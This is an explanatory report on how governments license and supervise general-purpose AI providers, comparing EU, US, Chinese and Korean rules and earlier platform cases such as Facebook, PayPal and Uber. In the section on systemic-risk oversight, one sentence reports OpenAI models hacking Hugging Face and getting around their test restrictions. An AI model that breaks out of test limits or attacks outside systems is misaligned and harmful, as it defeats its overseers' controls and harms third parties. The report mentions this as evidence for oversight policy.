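# Supervising general-purpose AI platforms: licensing, systemic-risk oversight and consumer protection

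## What a general-purpose AI platform is and what it means to supervise one

A general-purpose AI platform is a company that offers one or a few broadly capable AI models for many unrelated uses. It reaches people through its own assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and through products that other businesses build on its models. A bank's help desk, a tutoring app and a tool for drafting contracts may all run on the same model. To supervise such a company, a public authority needs the power to demand information, order changes and impose penalties. Governments have been writing laws for this since the early 2020s, but they still disagree about basic matters such as whether a new model should need permission before release.

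The EU's 2024 AI Act defines models, systems and providers separately but has no term for the company as a whole. In *Article 3*, published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own systems. A general-purpose AI system is a product based on such a model that can itself serve many purposes. The provider is whoever develops the model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. US bills use "developer" for roughly the same company.

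### How many people and businesses use these models

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The company's EU count covers only ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) gives it as about 159.1 million people a month, averaged over the six months to 31 March 2026, equivalent to roughly a third of the EU's population. Total use in the EU is presumably higher, because search users are only some of ChatGPT's users, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

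Figures for business use are older and less precise. OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers had built something with its tools and that its programming interface processed 6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a minute. The developer count does not show how many businesses use the tools, because a large firm may employ hundreds of developers and some developers are hobbyists. Neither figure counts the people who use a model inside another company's product, often without knowing whose model it is.

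### From the model to the person affected

An invented provider, Company A, makes the chain easier to follow. Its figures lie close to the lines that real laws and bills draw:

- It used 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train its main model.
- Its revenue was $4 billion last year and $7 billion over the past three years.
- It spent $12 billion on AI development over the same three years.
- Its assistant has 60 million monthly users in the EU.
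- It has 20,000 business customers. One is an online pharmacy whose assistant answers questions about medicines.

The chain starts with the model, which is a very large set of numbers (the weights) adjusted during training. Company A turns it into an assistant by adding standing instructions, filters, web search and a website. It also sells access through a programming interface, which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive an answer. The pharmacy's developers write their own instructions, connect the pharmacy's catalogue and publish the result under the pharmacy's name. A father then asks the pharmacy's assistant how much paracetamol he can give his four-year-old. The answer affects the child, who has no contract with anyone in the chain.

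Under the AI Act's definitions, Company A is the provider of the model, and the pharmacy is a "downstream provider" because it has integrated that model into its own system. If the pharmacy had bought a finished chatbot from a software vendor, the vendor would be the downstream provider and the pharmacy would be a "deployer", meaning a business that uses an AI system under its own authority. The father is neither, because the definition of deployer excludes personal use. Company A is also its own downstream provider when it runs its assistant, because the definition includes firms that integrate a model they made themselves. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a provider that builds its own model into a product and sells that product owes the duties for models as well as the duties for systems.

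Company A knows how it trained and tested the model, but it may never have looked at the pharmacy's instructions. The pharmacy knows its customers and medicines but cannot inspect the model, so it depends on documents from Company A. EU-OSHA (2024) lists an annex to the AI Act that covers this information for downstream providers. Company A can also replace the model behind the interface, which changes the behaviour of 20,000 products on the same day, even if the businesses offering them have changed nothing.

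The chain is also starting to run in both directions. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese edition of its conference recap, invites outside developers to offer their products inside ChatGPT to all 1.2 billion users. Engadget describes a feature that lets people spend their ChatGPT allowance inside other firms' apps, such as the note-taking service Notion. When an assistant also presents other businesses' products, it is harder to tell which company a user is dealing with.

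### Why regulators organised by sector see only part of it

A medicines authority can inspect the pharmacy, question its pharmacists and order it to switch the assistant off, but it normally has no power over how Company A trains the model behind it. A banking supervisor is in the same position when a bank runs its help desk on that model, as is a transport authority when a haulier uses it to plan loads. Suppose Company A ships an update that is slightly worse at converting units. The pharmacy's assistant gets a dose wrong, the bank's misstates a charge, and the haulier's overloads a lorry. Each authority receives a complaint about one business and doesn't see the other two complaints, so it may reasonably conclude that the business was careless.

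Sector regulation also fits general-purpose models poorly because sector regulators approve things for a purpose, such as a medicine for a condition or a vehicle for a load. The AI Act similarly defines "intended purpose" by the use that the provider specifies. A general-purpose model has no single specified use, so the medicines authority has nothing to assess until the pharmacy has built its product, months after Company A made its choices about training.

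Sector regulators are still useful. A medicines authority knows what a dangerous answer about paracetamol looks like, and a general AI supervisor mostly won't. The White House leaned towards sector regulators earlier in 2026. Under its policy framework, quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Congress must "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing agencies for each sector. That is sensible for the pharmacy's own conduct, but it leaves no one supervising the faulty update that caused all three complaints.

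### Three models of supervision

Proposals to fill the gap come in three basic models. They differ in what the authority acts on and at what moment.

Under licensing, an authority examines evidence about a model, or the company behind it, and the model stays off the market until the authority agrees to its release. This addresses dangers that are unknown at release, since a provider may not know what its new model can do in the wrong hands and cannot recall the weights once it publishes them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to licensing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to put them through tests at the Department of Energy before release, and hand over code, training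 data and weights on request. A full licence would also require the department's consent to the release, whereas the bill requires developers only to take part in the tests.

The word "licence" is easy to misread in this field. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would license independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the biggest developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), written for one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes no approval step for models. A covered developer would have to register with the Commerce Department and publish a report on each new model by the day of deployment. It could then release the model without waiting for a reply. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the model on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but release is the default and the government has to justify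 stopping it.

Systemic-risk oversight applies to the largest services or the most capable models for as long as they operate. It addresses harm to third parties, or to very many people at once. A provider and its customer can both be happy with a product that injures a stranger, and neither has much reason to pay to prevent the injury. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and later admitted to several other incidents in which its systems got around their test restrictions, according to Engadget. A licence that takes effect at release doesn't cover a model still being tested, but continuous oversight can, provided the law covers internal use.

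The usual tools are repeated risk assessments and outside audits. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries, very large services must assess their risks at least once a year and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They don't need anyone's permission to launch the function, however. The model's main weakness is that it depends on size, so a small company with a dangerous product can fall outside it.

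Consumer protection governs how a company treats the people who use and pay for its service. It exists because buyers cannot judge what they buy. The father cannot tell a correct dose from a wrong one stated confidently, and the pharmacy is hardly better able to judge a model when it chooses one. Some duties, such as truthful advertising, apply from the first day, but the authority mostly acts after a misleading claim or an injury, and it usually learns of a breach from complaints. Acting afterwards is tolerable for a billing error, which a refund can correct, but it is a poor remedy for a poisoned child. A bystander harmed by somebody else's use of the model may not count as a consumer at all.

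Actual laws combine the three models. The FRONTIER Act mainly follows the systemic-risk model and leaves consumer law unchanged. According to the sponsors' summary, the laws that states would keep include generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors. The DSA, by contrast, includes damage to consumer protection among the large-scale risks that very large services must assess.

### Three legal meanings of "systemic risk"

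The phrase "systemic risk" appears in three bodies of EU law that bear on Company A, and it names a different problem in each.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread along the value chain. For example, a model from Company A might give a user with little training enough help to attack a water utility. Because the definition depends on capabilities, an older, less capable model would be unlikely to meet it even with a huge audience.

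Article 34 of the DSA, reproduced in full in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lists the systemic risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The risk has to come from the design, functioning or use of a very large service. These services are singled out, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), because the widest reach brings the most potential for impact. Suppose Company A's assistant gives some of its 60 million EU users the wrong date for an election. Any model could make that mistake, even a mediocre one, but here it is a systemic risk because the assistant has so many users.

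The term "systemic risk" was first used in finance. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the banking crisis, defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the real economy. The concern is that failures will spread from one firm to the next, or hit many firms together because they share a supplier. If a dozen banks screen payments for fraud with Company A's model and its servers go down for a day, payments stop at all twelve. The model may still be safe and accurate, and users of the assistant may notice nothing.

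A supervisor needs different evidence for each problem: capability tests for the AI Act, data about users and content for the DSA, and, for finance, a map of which firms depend on which supplier. Compliance with one law is therefore weak evidence of compliance with another. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI, whose DSA duties add to its AI Act duties and do not fully match them.

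### The main laws and bills

Four of the six regimes below are law. The other two are American proposals, and their contents may well change.

| Regime | Date | Status in early December 2026 | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | In force, with duties starting in stages | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, heavier where a model carries systemic risk |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | October 2022 | In force; the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 | Risk assessments and audits for services with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
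| China's interim measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | In force | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services able to influence opinion |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety policies and incident reports from large developers |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Bill in House committees, under revision | Published safety frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency suspension |
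| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | October 2026 (press reports) | Draft; no sponsor when reported | Independent evaluation, and a court's power to halt a model |

The American rows depend on one another. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described SB 53's duties, including a 15-day limit for reporting incidents, while it was still a bill. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and the sponsors' summary names SB 53 as one of the statutes concerned. That clause may not become law as written. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the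 bill to override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

Anthropic's draft bill is even less settled. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model but not halt one itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered critics in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the text as a translation of the company's policy ideas for a small number of congressional offices and promised to revise the part that overrides state law.

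## How earlier digital intermediaries were regulated, and what followed

Opponents of AI licensing tend to cite the American internet of the 1990s, which grew up with very little liability, and supporters tend to cite Facebook. PayPal, peer-to-peer lending in China, and Uber in London bear more directly on licensing, because they needed a licence from the start or ended up needing one.

### Online hosts

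An online host stores and displays what other people post. In the mid-1990s, hosts were small by today's standards. Commercial online services had almost 12 million individual subscribers, and about 40 million people used the internet worldwide. Chief Judge Wilkinson gives both figures in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the appeal ruling that settled the meaning of the main American rule on hosts.

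That rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, in force since 8 February 1996. Congress was reacting to a May 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an online service that advertised its screening of posts. Because Prodigy screened posts, the court treated it as a publisher, strictly liable for a defamatory post it hadn't written. A host that never looked at its posts was safer, since a distributor is liable only for what it knows about. Section 230 removed this penalty for screening by barring courts from treating a host as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", whether the host edits the post, deletes it or does nothing.

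Kenneth Zeran's case tested how far this went. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a fake advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the attack. It listed Zeran's home phone number, which he couldn't change because he ran his business on it. AOL promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and more posts followed. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. The court accepted these facts as he alleged them and still ruled for AOL. Zeran never sued the person who wrote the posts, and he maintained that AOL had kept too few records for anyone to identify them.

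Zeran argued that a host that has received a complaint should answer for what it leaves up, as a bookseller would. Judge Wilkinson replied that every complaint would then need an investigation, a legal judgement and an immediate editorial decision, so a host with millions of posts would delete whatever anyone complained about. *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* (Carome, Jain and Coleman, 2010) reports that other courts consistently followed the ruling, though two of the three lawyers who wrote it had represented AOL in the case. The law professor Olivier Sylvain objects to the immunity that hosts keep even after they know about a harmful post, according to Fordham Law News' *AOL v. Zeran*.

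Copyright offers a partial test of Wilkinson's prediction, because Section 230 doesn't cover it. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998, a host is safe from damages only if it promptly removes material after a proper notice from the copyright owner. The person who posted the material can object, and the host must then restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Owners have sent a great many mistaken notices, and hosts often comply, so Wilkinson was right to expect too much deletion. He seems less right that the burden would be impossible, since YouTube opened in 2005 and became the world's largest video host under this rule.

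The EU's E-Commerce Directive of June 2000 extended a similar rule to illegal content of every kind. A host is not liable if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does, and governments may not order it to monitor everything. Article 4 also forbids member states to require prior authorisation for online services as such. The DSA later took over the liability rules and left Article 4 in place.

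Section 230 immunity let small American companies host users' posts without paying lawyers to review them. It also left people like Zeran with nobody to sue. Congress has barely changed it, apart from adding an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. The European rule suggests that hosting services can survive without full immunity. Most of the largest hosts are nonetheless American, though this may be due as much to capital and a huge home market as to Section 230.

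The immunity fits an AI assistant poorly in any case, because it covers other people's information, and the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a source of it. When the pharmacy's assistant tells a father how much paracetamol to give, Company A's model has written the answer, not a third party.

### Facebook under an FTC order

Facebook opened in 2004 and had 845 million monthly users by the end of 2011, up 39% in a year, according to the share-sale filing quoted in *A Selection of Fast Facts and Stats Found in the Facebook IPO* (Price, 2012). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a settlement with Facebook on 29 November 2011 and finalised it on 10 August 2012, according to its case index, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (FTC, 2012). The complaint had eight counts. In one example, recounted in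 *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019), Facebook had told users that outside apps would see only the data they needed, when the apps could see nearly everything.

Facebook denied wrongdoing and accepted a 20-year order. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) barred it from misstating how well it protected users' data, and required it to get express consent before sharing data beyond a user's settings and to run a documented privacy programme. Every two years, an outside professional chosen by Facebook and approved by an FTC official would assess the programme and certify that its controls gave "reasonable assurance" of protection. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but later ones only on request, within ten days. In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012), the majority promised close monitoring and penalties of up to $16,000 per violation.

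Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded in its first three reports, for periods ending in 2013, 2015 and 2017, that the programme was working (Insurance Journal, 2019). Meanwhile, about 270,000 people used a survey app run by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher. Through them, the app collected data on their friends, some 87 million people according to later estimates. The data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's executives learned of this in December 2015, in the middle of the third reporting period. CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* found nothing in the published report to show whether they had told PwC.

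The assessments could miss this because of what they tested. The privacy group EPIC, whose complaints had led to the order, sued to obtain the records. A passage it quotes from the second and third reports says that Facebook safeguarded data shared with outside developers by requiring them to agree to its policies. Facebook did require this, but according to the complaint that the FTC (2019) later summarised, it generally did nothing else to screen developers before giving them data, and its response to violations often depended on how much money a developer brought in. An assessor could therefore find the control in place and working as described even as developers obtained data without further screening.

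PwC's methods and remit made a discovery even less likely. PwC (2018) listed its procedures as inquiry, observation and inspection, and EPIC describes interviews with Facebook staff. The firm checked compliance only with the FTC order and said it was not checking compliance with privacy law in general, the Daily Herald reported. Its 2015 report left out "independently operated affiliates", although Facebook had been buying companies. FTC staff questioned the treatment of acquisitions in 2015 and 2017 but, according to EPIC, accepted the written replies both times without further inquiry.

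EPIC told Congress that the transfer of data "could have been avoided" if the FTC had done its job. That claim is probably too strong for the 2015 report, which covered a period ending in February 2015, when the collection was already under way. But a tougher first report, in 2013, might have identified the design that let apps reach friends' data.

News reports exposed the misuse in March 2018, and the FTC opened an investigation. PwC did not reach its first adverse conclusion until June 2019. It found that Facebook had not properly authorised developers or set up an adequate way to handle privacy incidents, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

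On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The three commissioners in the majority argued in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that this was far more than the agency could expect to win in court. Commissioner Chopra dissented because he thought Facebook had gained more than that by breaking the earlier order, and he noted that the majority cited no estimate of those gains. Without one, it is hard to say who was right. His other objection is easier to assess, because the new order still let Facebook decide how much data to collect, provided that it documented its decisions, and did not change the advertising business that rewarded collection.

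The new rules for assessors improved on the old ones by requiring them to gather their own facts, take samples and run tests, rather than rely mainly on what managers told them. The FTC could also remove assessors. Its chairman told a senator that the agency had already "effectively removed" lax assessors by declining to approve them again, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019). An assessment under the new rules, covering October 2020 to April 2021, found gaps in the programme. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* records that the agency considered these gaps a substantial risk to the public.

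Acting on such findings took much longer. In May 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta, formerly Facebook, from releasing new or changed products until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. This is close to requiring approval before release, with a private assessor in place of the authority. Meta disputed the agency's findings and its power to reopen the order. An appeals court sent the dispute back to a lower court in May 2025 (Perlman, 2025, *DC Circ. Orders Closer Look At FTC's $5B Meta Privacy Deal*), and the government was still opposing Meta's renewed motion in April 2026 (MLex, 2026, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*). On 12 November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC's proposal, Meta's lawyer was again telling a judge that the court, not the FTC, controls the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has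 Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). A single state may have imposed a larger penalty in the meantime. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay five times the FTC's penalty for misleading the public about privacy.

### PayPal

PayPal began letting people send money by email in late 1999. It paid users to sign up and to recruit their friends, and by the end of 2001 it had 12.8 million accounts. Nobody had yet settled whether it was a bank, which holds customers' balances, or a money transmitter like Western Union, which only passes payments along. PayPal warned investors in its share prospectus that its status under financial services law was unclear.

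In February 2002, just as PayPal was about to sell shares to the public, Louisiana told it to stop serving residents until it had a licence, and New York's banking department considered it to be engaged in unauthorised banking. PayPal changed how it held customers' money, and the department later accepted that it could operate as a money transmitter. The federal agency that insures bank deposits also advised that PayPal was not a bank. PayPal then obtained licences state by state. These typically require a financial guarantee, regular examinations, and safe assets to cover what the company owes its customers.

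A European directive of September 2000 had already created a licence category for companies like PayPal, called "electronic money institutions". These needed at least €1 million in starting capital and faced limits on how they could invest customers' funds. PayPal obtained this licence in Britain in 2004 and a full banking licence in Luxembourg in 2007, which let it serve the whole EU.

PayPal is the mildest of the five cases. Regulators arrived more than two years after launch, yet the company kept growing and customers did not lose their balances in a collapse. It helped that PayPal bore much of the cost of fraud itself, which gave it its own reasons to limit fraud. It also helped that regulators knew what they wanted, because money transmission was an old business with old rules. Louisiana only had to decide that an existing test applied to PayPal.

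### Peer-to-peer lending in China

A peer-to-peer lending platform matches people who have savings with people who want to borrow. China's first opened in Shanghai in 2007, and for eight years no national authority was clearly responsible for overseeing the business. The number of platforms grew into the thousands. Many also pooled savers' money, promised fixed returns and used new deposits to cover bad loans.

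Ezubao was the worst known case. It opened in July 2014 and took more than 50 billion yuan (then about $7.6 billion) from some 900,000 people before police shut it down in December 2015. According to the state news agency Xinhua, about 95% of the investments it advertised were fake. A Beijing court sentenced its founder to life in prison in 2017.

The central government did not put the banking regulator in charge of the sector until July 2015. Detailed rules followed in August 2016, requiring platforms to register with local financial authorities, place customers' money in custody at a bank and stop guaranteeing returns. An individual could borrow no more than 200,000 yuan on one platform. By the regulator's count, 1,778 platforms had already failed or run into trouble by the end of June 2016, about 43% of all those ever opened.

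Registration was formally a filing duty, but local authorities became responsible in practice for any platform whose filing they accepted, and after Ezubao few officials wanted that responsibility. The government set a deadline of June 2018 and then let it pass. Many platforms collapsed that summer as savers rushed to withdraw their money. From late 2019 official policy was to close the platforms or turn them into small-loan companies. In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said that savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, and that November a senior official announced that no platforms were left.

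China supervised the platforms too little for eight years, then introduced a registration process that hardly any of them could complete. The second failure is more useful to people designing AI rules. A duty to register becomes a licensing requirement if officials can refuse to accept filings, and it becomes a ban if they are blamed for accepting them. The platforms probably would not have survived even under a working registration system, since so many were insolvent by 2016.

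### Uber in London

Uber started in London in 2012 with a licence from Transport for London (TfL). Anyone who takes bookings for private hire cars there needs one, and TfL must be satisfied that the operator is "fit and proper". Uber received the standard five-year licence, as a local minicab office would. By September 2017 it claimed to have 3.5 million users and 40,000 drivers in the city.

That month TfL refused to renew Uber's licence. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes to the police and obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal-record checks. It also cited Greyball, software that could have been used to keep officials from seeing the real app. Uber appealed and could legally keep operating in the meantime. By the hearing in June 2018, it had conceded that the refusal was justified and argued that it had since changed. A magistrate granted it a 15-month licence,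 with conditions that included an independent report on its systems every six months.

TfL then granted Uber only two more months, and in November 2019 it again refused to renew the licence. A change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts. Someone other than the booked driver had driven at least 14,000 trips, all of them uninsured. Uber appealed, tightened its identity checks and won an 18-month licence from a magistrate in September 2020. TfL itself granted a 30-month licence in March 2022.

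TfL refused Uber a licence twice in just over two years, but Uber kept operating throughout. The refusals did change how it reported crimes, checked identities and dealt with TfL. The short licences probably had more effect than the refusals, because each one set a date by which Uber had to show improvement. Under a five-year licence, the account-sharing problem would have continued until somebody complained.

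A Barcelona taxi association argued that Uber was breaking local licensing rules. Uber replied that it was an online intermediary, which would have brought it under the E-Commerce Directive and its ban on prior authorisation. On 20 December 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber's main service was transport, so member states could license it as such. The court found that Uber had created the market its drivers worked in and had decisive influence over their conditions, including the maximum fare. Two years later, the same court ruled that Airbnb was an online intermediary, because hosts could let their rooms without the platform and set their own prices.

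### How the usual lessons hold up

These five cases give little support to the claim that early rules stifle growth. Uber needed a licence before its first London booking and had 40,000 drivers five years later. PayPal entered Europe after the electronic money rules were in place. Section 230 is better evidence for the claim, but YouTube grew under the stricter copyright rule during the same period. The sample is biased, though, because all five cases concern services that became large. A company that gave up because a licence cost too much would not appear among them. The early rules also cost little to meet, so the cases provide very little evidence about a requirement on the scale of drug approval, with years of trials before the first sale.

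The timing of a rule seems to matter most when losses are irreversible and when the authority has no existing rule to apply. In China, rules came too late to protect savers, and Ezubao's customers lost money they could not recover. PayPal's regulators were also late, but little damage followed. The FTC's Facebook order came before Kogan's app and already included outside assessments. An earlier order would not have helped if the assessor still checked only whether developers had accepted the terms, not what they did with the data.

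The standard view is that licensing gives an authority leverage only if it might really refuse a licence. London's experience with Uber partly supports this. Londoners had black cabs and other apps, so Transport for London could have managed without Uber, and Uber had to take the threat of exclusion seriously even though it never had to leave. The FTC had no similar threat to use against Facebook. It could seek penalties, or spend years in court trying to rewrite its order. But refusal can also be too easy. Chinese officials risked more by accepting a platform than by leaving its status undecided, and well-run platforms disappeared along with the fraudulent ones.

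An authority would find it harder to refuse Company A than Uber. If it withdrew the company's main model, 20,000 businesses would have to find a replacement, and some of their products would stop working that day. A threat to refuse a new model is far more credible, since customers can stay on the old one. An authority therefore has more leverage before a release than after it. Short approvals with fixed review dates would preserve some of that leverage, but only if customers could switch to another provider without too much expense or disruption.

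The best-supported lesson is that a company's legal duties depend on how it is classified. Zeran lost because the court treated a distributor as a kind of publisher. PayPal's duties depended on whether it was a bank, and Uber's in Barcelona on whether it sold transport. Regulators still need to check the label against what the company does. Chinese rules classified the lending platforms as "information intermediaries" while many of them were operating as unlicensed banks. AI companies already face similar questions about classification, as ChatGPT's designation as a search engine shows.

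### Where the comparison breaks down

Each of these businesses had one main function. TfL knew what made a taxi ride safe, and Louisiana knew what made a money transmitter solvent. No single test of that kind covers Company A's model. Facebook was the broadest of the five, and its supervisor struggled most to define compliance.

Most of the people harmed could also see the harm. Zeran received the phone calls, and savers could not withdraw their money. Supervisors can rely on complaints when people know they have been harmed. Facebook was the exception, where misuse went unpunished for years because 87 million people did not know that an app had taken their data. AI harms will often be hidden in a similar way. A father who gives his child the wrong dose may never connect the illness with the assistant's answer, and a bank's customer won't know which model flagged a payment as fraud.

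The last difference is how long an inspection's findings stay accurate. PayPal moved money in 2007 much as it had in 2002, and an Uber driver who passed a check one month was still the same driver the next. Software changes did open gaps in Uber's service between inspections, as London's account-sharing problem shows, but they did not give Uber abilities that TfL had never considered. Company A can replace its model overnight with one that can write working attacks on computer networks, which the old one could not do. Under a two-year cycle like PwC's, an assessor might certify a model that customers stopped using eighteen months earlier.

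## Deciding which companies and models to cover

PayPal and Uber were already in business when regulators had to decide how to classify them. A law on general-purpose AI can avoid some of that trouble by stating its trigger, the fact about a company or model that brings it under the rules. The usual trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often with an added revenue test for the heavier duties. Compute is convenient, but it has become a less reliable sign of what a model can do.

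### What the possible triggers measure

A company can estimate training compute before it starts training, so a regulator can know in advance which models to expect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, adds that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute and that data-centre operators may be able to check the figure. Compute also tracks ability to some degree, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a strong correlation between the two among models of the same type. But models for different media need very different amounts of compute, and the figure doesn't show how many people use a model or for what. The California report advises against using compute alone to decide which models to cover.

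Accountants already audit revenue, and it is a fair guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department. But it doesn't track danger well, because a lab can spend for years before it sells anything. Spending on AI development is closer to the activity that creates the risk, but the law has to define it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company books it. The list omits the cost of running a model for customers, so a company near the spending threshold has a reason to classify ambiguous data-centre costs as running costs.

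A law can use the number of users to measure a company's reach. California's SB 942, for example, requires AI companies with more than 1 million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But Company A's 60 million users don't include people like the father, who use its model through another company's product.

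Testing for dangerous capabilities looks like the most direct trigger. Lawmakers worried about cyberattacks, for example, could cover models that help with them. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. Researchers also disagree about how to measure some of them, and a capability may emerge halfway through training. The Center for Data Innovation nonetheless wants Congress to have a federal testing body write a definition based on relevant capabilities. That could work if the law required testing from companies it already covered on other grounds, because they couldn't escape coverage by failing to test.

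An authority can also designate a company or model by decision. This covers cases that the formulas miss, but it takes time, and the company can't be sure of its duties until the authority decides.

### The thresholds in current laws and bills

The EU AI Act combines several of these triggers. It defines models with systemic risk by their capabilities and uses training compute as evidence. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Companies can often forecast this before training starts because they allocate compute well ahead, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

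To rebut the presumption, the provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the size of the model and its data, and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

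Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar definitions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares.

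South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also use state-of-the-art techniques and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A separate duty to appoint a local representative depends on a company's revenue or number of Korean users.

The FRONTIER Act's three tiers share a compute threshold. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains roughly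 five companies. These figures could change, because Trahan had not yet published her revised text on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if the computing for training costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices and, where the operator offers the system to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Company A's 3 × 10²⁶ training operations cost about $420 million.

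The table also includes Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, which would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI.

| Rule | Threshold | Company A's figure | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | More than 10²⁵ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes, by a factor of 30 |
| EU AI Act, designation | Commission decision on capability or impact | 20,000 business customers worldwide | It could, but the presumption already does |
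| SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million last year | $4 billion | Yes |
| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus the technology and risk tests | 3 × 10²⁶ | Probably |
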